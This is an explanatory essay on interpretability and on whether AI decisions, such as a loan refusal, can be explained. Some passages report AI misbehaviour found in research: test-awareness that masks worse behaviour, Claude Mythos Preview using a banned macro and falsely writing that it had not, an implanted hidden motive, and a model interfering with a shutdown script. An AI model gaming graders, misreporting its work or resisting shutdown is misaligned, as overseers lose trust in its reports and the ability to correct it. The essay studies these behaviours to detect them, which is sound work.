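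This is not yet evidence that the training would help a refused borrower. Reasoning can predict a decision perfectly and still omit its cause, as both of Garcia's explanations did. To find out, someone would have to train a model this way and then repeat the test with the sentence about religion. Training a model to reason at greater length may not be enough. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a related model without that training, and found the same number of unmentioned influences on loan decisions in both. However, Young cites a comparison using hints in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models.

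### What the account is worth to the applicant

If the chain of thought misstates the applicant's income or counts time spent on childcare against her, she has a specific point to contest, and the bank should look into it even if nobody can show that it decided the outcome. But if the chain of thought doesn't mention her nationality, she can't conclude that her nationality didn't affect the decision.

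A borrower who has been refused a loan by a language model should be wary of its advice about her next application. Arcuschin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mayne and colleagues, who asked language models for the smallest change to an input that would alter their answer. The models couldn't do this reliably, and suggested changes that were larger than necessary or too small to work. A borrower who followed such advice could pay off more debt than she needed to, or pay off too little and be refused again.

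The bank can check both the reasons and the advice as it would check a counterfactual. If the model's text gives the gap in employment as the reason, the bank can remove the gap, submit the file several times and count the approvals. If the refusals continue, the gap was probably not decisive. This check takes little effort for one application, and a bank that sends out the text without it has no good grounds for claiming to meet the EU court's test.

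The bank should also keep any chain of thought it receives at the time of the decision. If it asks the model again months later, when she appeals, it will get newly generated reasons, possibly from a newer version, and they may not match the ones in her letter.

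## What can researchers read inside a frontier model?

Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation behind an answer, including activity that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. But the record is an enormous list of numbers. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these numbers and the weights to try to work out the steps a network takes to compute its output.

### One neuron, several meanings

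Researchers can start with a single neuron, collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for something they share. For many neurons, the inputs seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If a neuron in the bank's model responded to missed payments, French poetry and tennis scores, an analyst who saw it active during a refusal could conclude very little about why the model refused.

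The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would then be a combination of activity in several neurons, and each neuron would take part in several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in tiny networks, one of which was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. It could store more when each was rarely active, though they then interfered with each other somewhat.

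Picture the activations of two neurons as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and five concepts as arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart. To read a concept, measure how far the current activity reaches along its arrow. If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 1, the five readings are:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The network can ignore anything below 0.4, which leaves the right answer. But if the first and third concepts are present together, the readings are:

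0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

Now the only reading above 0.4 is for the second concept, which is absent. Such mistakes do little harm to a network if those concepts rarely occur together. Someone who looks at the neurons one at a time has a worse problem, because the first neuron helps represent all five concepts.

### Splitting activity into features

If concepts are arrows, the first job is to find them. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on a large sample of the first one's activations. It has a long list of internal features, usually many more than the first network has neurons. For each set of activations x, it chooses a strength for every feature, f₁ to fₘ, and adds the features together to produce a copy, x̂. Training minimises:

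‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the copy and the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Feature strengths cannot be negative.

Suppose two neurons in the bank's model have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: "debt", which points along (1, 0), "gap in employment", along (0, 1), and "childcare", along (0.6, 0.8). It can copy the activations perfectly in two ways. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are:

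3 × debt + 4 × gap: 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7

5 × childcare: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

Training therefore favours "childcare" alone. Its strength would end up at 4.95 rather than 5, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error in the copy.

A researcher or another language model proposes a label for each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The penalty only favours short descriptions, so it can't guarantee that the bank's model itself uses "childcare" rather than the other two. An autoencoder gives researchers a vocabulary for describing the network's activity, but they still have to connect that vocabulary to a decision.

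### Looking for something specific

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. She could collect activations from a thousand loan files, label each file by whether it mentions childcare, and fit the weights w and the constant b in:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

If training gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −3, activations of 3 and 4 produce a sum of 2 and a probability of 88%. Activations of 3 and 0 produce a sum of −1.2 and a probability of 23%.

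Probes take little enough compute to run on every input, but each one detects only the property its makers labelled. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. If a file refers to a loan applicant as "she" throughout, the activations will probably encode the applicant's sex, whether or not it affects the loan decision.

### From Dallas to Austin

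Finding out what affected an answer requires tracing how one feature leads to another. Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They drew attribution graphs, diagrams in which each point is a feature and each arrow shows how much one feature raised or lowered another. To make one, they:

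1. trained a replacement for the model's neurons, with 30 million features that imitate what the neurons compute
2. ran a prompt through it, copied the original model's attention patterns, and added error terms wherever the replacement differed from the original
3. calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer
4. removed everything that had little effect, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

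In the third step, the earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature.

Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the word "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have both recalled the answer and worked it out.

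But the graph describes the replacement model, so it's only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside Claude while it processed the prompt. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "Texas" features hardly changed.

In the most convincing test, the researchers recorded which "California" features were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason for this change to produce California's capital.

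### How Claude adds

Lindsey's team also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. The researchers traced the answer again with this follow-up question included and found the same two paths.

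According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add by being rewarded for right answers, but learned to explain addition from text in which people describe their own methods. The mismatch is more direct evidence of an unfaithful explanation than the tests with hints, because the researchers could compare the explanation with steps they had found inside the model. However, this evidence covers only one kind of sum in one model.

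Tracing one prompt can reveal parts of a mechanism that the model reuses in other contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9, which is part of the addition mechanism, was also active while the model completed a citation of a journal's 36th volume. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

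### A trace closer to a decision about a person

In a medical example, the prompt described a woman in the 30th week of pregnancy with severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt, and so were features for a gallbladder problem. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

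The refused loan applicant would like such a trace, showing whether "gap in employment" features led to "decline". But the pregnancy case was a textbook example. In a less clear case, the model asked a tired, breathless man about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured a small fraction of what the model did. The published prompts are also short, whereas a loan file runs to thousands of words.

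### Were the neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs because they believed individual neurons were too tangled to study. Several results in 2026 challenged that belief. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a trace of a model's computation can be as compact with neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's features. They found the steps from city to state to capital in small sets of neurons, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

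Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that introduced the classic example of superposition, but now thinks its authors misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata says the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

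InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. They did not mix unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would in a network with too few neurons.

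Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and between 2 and 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of functions had developed from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

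In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% is partly due to better tools, but the two studies used different models and definitions, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure progress. Cammarata admits the newer figure depends on what counts as "one thing", and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

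Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model used the descriptions to pick out the passages that would activate a neuron, and was right 95% of the time.

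That test is easier than it sounds, because the alternatives were random text. A description such as "mentions Colorado" will separate a passage about Denver from a recipe, but perhaps not from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. In one, they simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

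In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, is active for both the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two subjects that otherwise look unrelated.

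In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as superposition would suggest, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

If neurons are mostly readable, researchers can begin by studying the model itself, without the errors that a replacement introduces. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons, used without extra training, detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

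The amount of reading remains daunting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire posted under a pseudonym, measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At that rate, a loan file of 5,000 tokens would involve:

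286,000 × 5,000 = 1.43 billion activations

Other researchers were also sceptical of Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be true, because people could know the main function of most neurons and still be unable to say how hundreds of thousands of them combined to produce "decline".

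### Putting activity into words

Newer methods reduce how much researchers must read by having software describe the activity in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could give this oracle activations from the loan case and ask whether they encode the fact that the applicant has children. The paper trains the oracle on questions with known answers, then tests it on harder tasks, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

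A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations h into a written description, and the second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², on the principle that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of their information. The researchers score the result as:

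1 − (average reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions do contain inventions, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specific details, and claims more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The poem's ending changed as they intended about half the time.

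The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words for each layer of the network. It estimates how a small change in that layer's internal activity would alter the chance of each word appearing now or later, averaged over many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers replaced the internal activity for "Soccer" with that for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

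The lens never captures more than 10% of the total variation in the model's activity, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token. If "religion" were missing from the lens's list during a loan decision, the bank could not conclude that the model had ignored the applicant's religion.

### Uses on released models

Developers already use these methods when they assess models for release. During safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so it might behave worse outside one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called this an influential case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The result explains a tendency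 across a set of tests and is a reason to give less weight to the model's good behaviour in them.

The clearest success came in 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, when researchers traced a recurring behaviour to training examples they could correct. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, suggesting that the model represented the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

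Another investigation of Opus 4.6 explained a single response. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92". A bank whose model consults a credit register would want to know whether the model could disregard the register's data in the same way.

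A more worrying case occurred during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, stored shortcuts for a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work. Like the calculator case, this is a single episode, and the evidence about the model's aim comes from generated descriptions, which could be wrong.

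Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also estimates how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Signs of recognition appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of a sample of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually recognised, but the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which supports the measure. If the measure is accurate, a regulator who tests a lending model on artificial applications should worry that the model may treat real ones differently.

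To test whether such descriptions help find an unknown fault, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model with an implanted hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder was a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts with it.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic's work on its own models. Outsiders can't repeat this work because the company keeps Claude's weights secret, but it has released its code and autoencoders for several open-weight models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team also uses its methods to investigate incidents, such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems, where it matters a lot how the model had represented its situation. The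 team's main goal for years was to understand the whole mechanism of a neural network, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that its priorities had shifted towards problems like these, partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

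## Why can no one yet fully explain a frontier model?

A full explanation of a frontier model would let someone trace any output back through the network to its causes, and predict what the model would do with an input nobody has tried. So far, researchers can explain some individual answers and a few recurring faults. This is partly because of a shortage of labour, which more people, better tools or AI assistants could relieve. But some obstacles come from mathematics, or from how much a person can take in, and would remain even with unlimited labour.

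### How much of the computation can researchers trace?

Anthropic's attribution graphs gave insight into only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes why the method often falls short.

The replacement model behind each graph is an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or made with very high confidence, so the two would probably match more often on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, which means the copy failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the variation in the neurons' output.

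Nobody can interpret the error terms that fill these gaps in a graph, and some graphs contain little else. The researchers once asked Claude, in scrambled spelling, for a program that steals passwords. Claude refused, but the graph contained almost nothing except error terms for the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. When the researchers asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Claude answered B. The graph traced that answer to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. A trace of a loan decision could easily have the same gap, because the model uses attention to connect facts from different parts of the file.

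Inactive features can also help explain a model's output, but a graph normally shows only the active ones. For example, Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. If Claude invents a fact about someone, the cause may be that the "can't answer" features were off.

Reading a graph is also slow. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gives a figure of a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. If three hours were enough for 50 words, a loan file of 4,000 words would take:

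(4,000 ÷ 50) × 3 hours = 240 hours

That is six working weeks for one applicant, and probably an underestimate, since any part of the file can affect how the model processes later parts. The researchers already simplify their graphs, typically cutting them to a tenth of their size. This loses about a fifth of the behaviour a graph accounted for, and tens of thousands of connections can still remain.

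Researchers also haven't identified all the concepts a model uses. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Most of these limits come from labour and tools, and the neuron-based methods of 2026 already avoid the copying errors.

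### Are the features the right ones?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoder's features with an ordinary linear probe trained on the model's activations. They trained both methods on one collection of requests, some of them disguised with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, then tested them on other collections and on tricks not used in training. Some of the new requests only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

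The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on those requests, because a classifier built from a few of its features should be hard to fool if the features match the model's real concepts. Yet no single feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

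Other tests have also found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which autoencoders looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce data fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

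That is awkward for the field, which had often judged progress by the quality of the copy. The DeepMind team admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, that it made this mistake for much of 2024. It has since given up on complete reverse-engineering and now picks a safety problem, finds a task where it can measure success, and tries the simplest method first.

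It bases this approach on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that work, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. The tool that worked best came from comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

Despite these results, DeepMind's researchers still recommend autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and used them to find formatting quirks that would have spoiled their own experiment. But they doubt that a model contains a single set of "true concepts", and if it doesn't, more work on autoencoders won't find one.

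### When several explanations fit

Suppose two neurons in the bank's model push towards "decline", one because of high debts and the other because of missed payments, and either is enough to produce a refusal. The applicant has both problems. If one analyst keeps only the first neuron and another keeps only the second, both still get "decline". Each has found a part of the network that reproduces the decision, but they would give the applicant different reasons. Switching off one neuron at a time doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the model still declines the applicant in both cases.

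In this case a careful analyst could find both causes and report them. Larger networks offer many more combinations, and the analyst may have no good way to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues concluded that the field's own criteria need not single out one explanation of a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) builds on this result and measures how much it would matter if a company had to file such an explanation with a regulator.

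The test gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, the well-studied task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. To find the circuit, the part of the network that produces the answer, an analyst has to make seven technical choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under the EU's AI Act.

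Nine different statements came out. The most common accounted for 41.1% of the analyses and the next for 28.5%. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) ≈ 0.73

The two most common statements also contradict each other, since one locates the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and the other in its late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections. Mahale also wrote statements for affected persons, based on Article 86. The simplest had only two possible versions, yet two analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

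The exact figures depend on the mix of analyses. One of the four measures of the effect almost always produced a circuit, while the other three usually failed to, so that measure supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task. The circuits still contained some information, because they disagreed less than random circuits of the same size (27% compared with 42%).

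If a regulator prescribed how to measure the effect, which was the most influential choice, disagreement would only fall from 73% to 59%. If it prescribed all seven choices, every analyst would file the same statement, but that wouldn't make the statement true. Researchers need better criteria for what counts as the right explanation, or they have to report several, because more hours of work won't solve this problem.

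### Problems that are hard for any computer

Perhaps analysts should look for the smallest circuit that produces the decision, since it would leave out everything irrelevant. Checking a candidate is easy, because a computer can run it and see whether the answer is still "decline". But a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets. For only 300 neurons:

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A method might not need to try them all, just as a route planner doesn't try every road. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many versions of the problem, no method is fast on every network. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. For many of these versions, no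 fast method can guarantee even an approximately right answer, and using a network with fewer layers doesn't remove the difficulty.

This is a limit in principle, but it concerns only the worst case. Finding the best delivery routes is also hard in the worst case, yet companies routinely find good ones. Trained networks may be easier to explain than the hardest ones mathematicians can construct. The proofs also cover only multilayer perceptrons, which are one component of a language model. Adolfi and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the problem is no easier in practice, since current shortcuts often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

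They also show that more modest questions are manageable. A developer could remove neurons from the bank's model one at a time until "decline" changes to "approve", which takes at most n steps for n neurons. The neurons left just before the change are enough to produce the refusal, and the last one removed is a breaking point. This set may include thousands of neurons that do nothing, so it isn't a good explanation, but it gives the developer somewhere to intervene.

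A circuit that matches the model on every possible input is also harder to find than a circuit for one decision. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain why circuits that look right on tested examples fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees. With these, an analyst would at least know how far to trust a result.

### How good stories mislead researchers

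Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. A research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model described how to get there by train in Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work found that if a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently overridden the old fact without removing it. Both explanations fit the first experiment, and the difference would matter a lot to a developer trying to delete dangerous knowledge.

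Another group found a clear pattern in sentences that strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an older language model. On a different dataset, the neuron responded to another kind of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, but the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Addition is a rare case where researchers can check their labels fully. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled many features when judging from examples of text. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "ends in 5". Nobody can list every possible gap in employment, so a similar mistake in labelling the loan model's features could go unnoticed.

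A good defence against a wrong explanation is to use it to make a prediction that could fail. Nanda's team studied a model that interfered with a script meant to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Its chain of thought suggested a simpler explanation, that the model treated finishing its assigned mathematics problems as the more important instruction. The team could test this without looking inside the network. They added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the resistance disappeared.

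### Who can look, and at which model

Outsiders can't use most of these methods without the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tracing software that works on open-weight models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't use the software on that model, and neither can the applicant's lawyer.

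Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published its traces of the model in March 2025. The traces covered short prompts, but by then Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering. A replacement model imitates one network, so researchers have to train another for each new model, at considerable cost.

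No mathematical law prevents a developer from admitting independent inspectors, or from keeping a version of its model available for as long as a bank uses it to make decisions.

### Can an explanation be short and complete?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more fundamental objection. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

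A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and according to the commentary, rare cases will be left out first. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones. A short account of the loan model might be right about ordinary applicants but wrong about a woman with an unusual career.

Counting supports part of this. A one-kilobyte paragraph contains 8,000 bits, so at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such paragraphs are possible. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so vastly more models are possible. If each model is described in one such paragraph, many models must share the same description, and readers can't learn from it how those models differ.

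But a person rarely needs to know everything that distinguishes one model from another. "Would the bank have approved her without the gap in her employment?" has a one-word answer, however large the model is. The DeepMind team makes this point about Sonnet 4.5. Researchers understood little of that model but could still show that its good test results were misleading. The commentary's claim that returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is hard to defend now that Anthropic's researchers have traced Claude's language-switching to faulty training examples.

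Partial explanations are better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problems, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because they could easily have missed one. The succinctness argument is therefore strongest against assurances that nothing is wrong.

The commentary recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual mechanisms, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. Part of its evidence is that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers. This approach has clear practical uses, and the tool that worked on Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind. But the approach does not provide the step-by-step account that a full explanation would need.

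Nanda has reached a similar position from inside the field. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, and told Wiblin that he now sees no path to understanding them deeply and reliably in time. He has gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", with interpretability as one safeguard among several. Wiblin describes the remaining hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Taken literally, the chance of seeing a particular concept in a particular decision would be:

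0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

A developer who runs thousands of tests could find the method useful, as long as its misses are random. If it always misses the same tenth of the concepts, more tests won't reveal them. The loan applicant has only one decision to understand, and the method could miss what mattered in it about one time in five.

### Amodei's target and AI assistants

In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a scan that reliably diagnoses problems in even very advanced models. He also said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

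As of December 2026, the nearer goal looks unlikely to be met on time. The tools are improving quickly, but even with the best of them, Anthropic's AI auditor missed a model's implanted motive in at least 85% of attempts. The test was hard, and real faults may be easier or harder to find than implanted ones. The longer forecast is still plausible, partly because it doesn't require a full explanation of a model, and faults may be detectable without one.

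AI systems may speed up this work, because they now do much of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists agents that carry out investigations among the field's successes, and in 2026 Goodfire's researchers had agents describe a large model's neurons one by one. If agents could do the 240 hours of reading in a few minutes, the labour for a single loan file would no longer be a serious obstacle. But the bank would then have an AI-written summary of an enormous graph, which someone would also have to check.

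Agents could also help with disagreement between analysts by repeating an analysis under thousands of settings and reporting only the conclusions that hold in nearly all of them. Mahale proposes letting a company file a statement only if at least 80% of the analyses agree on it. None of the statements in the study met that threshold. The simplest version for affected people had the most support, at 73%.

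## Does understanding a system give people control over it?

Understanding a system sometimes gives people control over it, but not always, and people can also change systems they don't understand. People who call for explanations often assume that control will follow. But even if researchers could explain the bank's model perfectly, someone would still have to change the model, or the decision about the applicant.

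| | People could change it | People could not change it |
|---|---|---|
| **People understood it** | Britain's calculated exam grades, 2020 | Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2016 to 2019 |
| **People did not understand it** | A language model that follows a written instruction | American visa revocations under "Catch and Revoke", 2025 |

The British government explained how it had calculated grades to replace cancelled exams, and after protests it largely went back to teachers' assessments. Australians knew by the end of 2016 that Robodebt averaged people's annual income, but the scheme ran until 2019. Companies routinely control language models with written instructions, although nobody can fully trace how an instruction changes the model's calculation. In the visa case, Pamuk argues that the public could neither understand the policy nor hold the government accountable for it.

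Understanding a system is neither sufficient for controlling it, as Robodebt shows, nor necessary, as the language model shows. How we classify a case also depends on whose control we mean. Some people won their own appeals against Robodebt debts but couldn't stop the scheme. A British student who understood the grading formula could do little about her grade until thousands of others protested too.

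### Finding a fact and changing it

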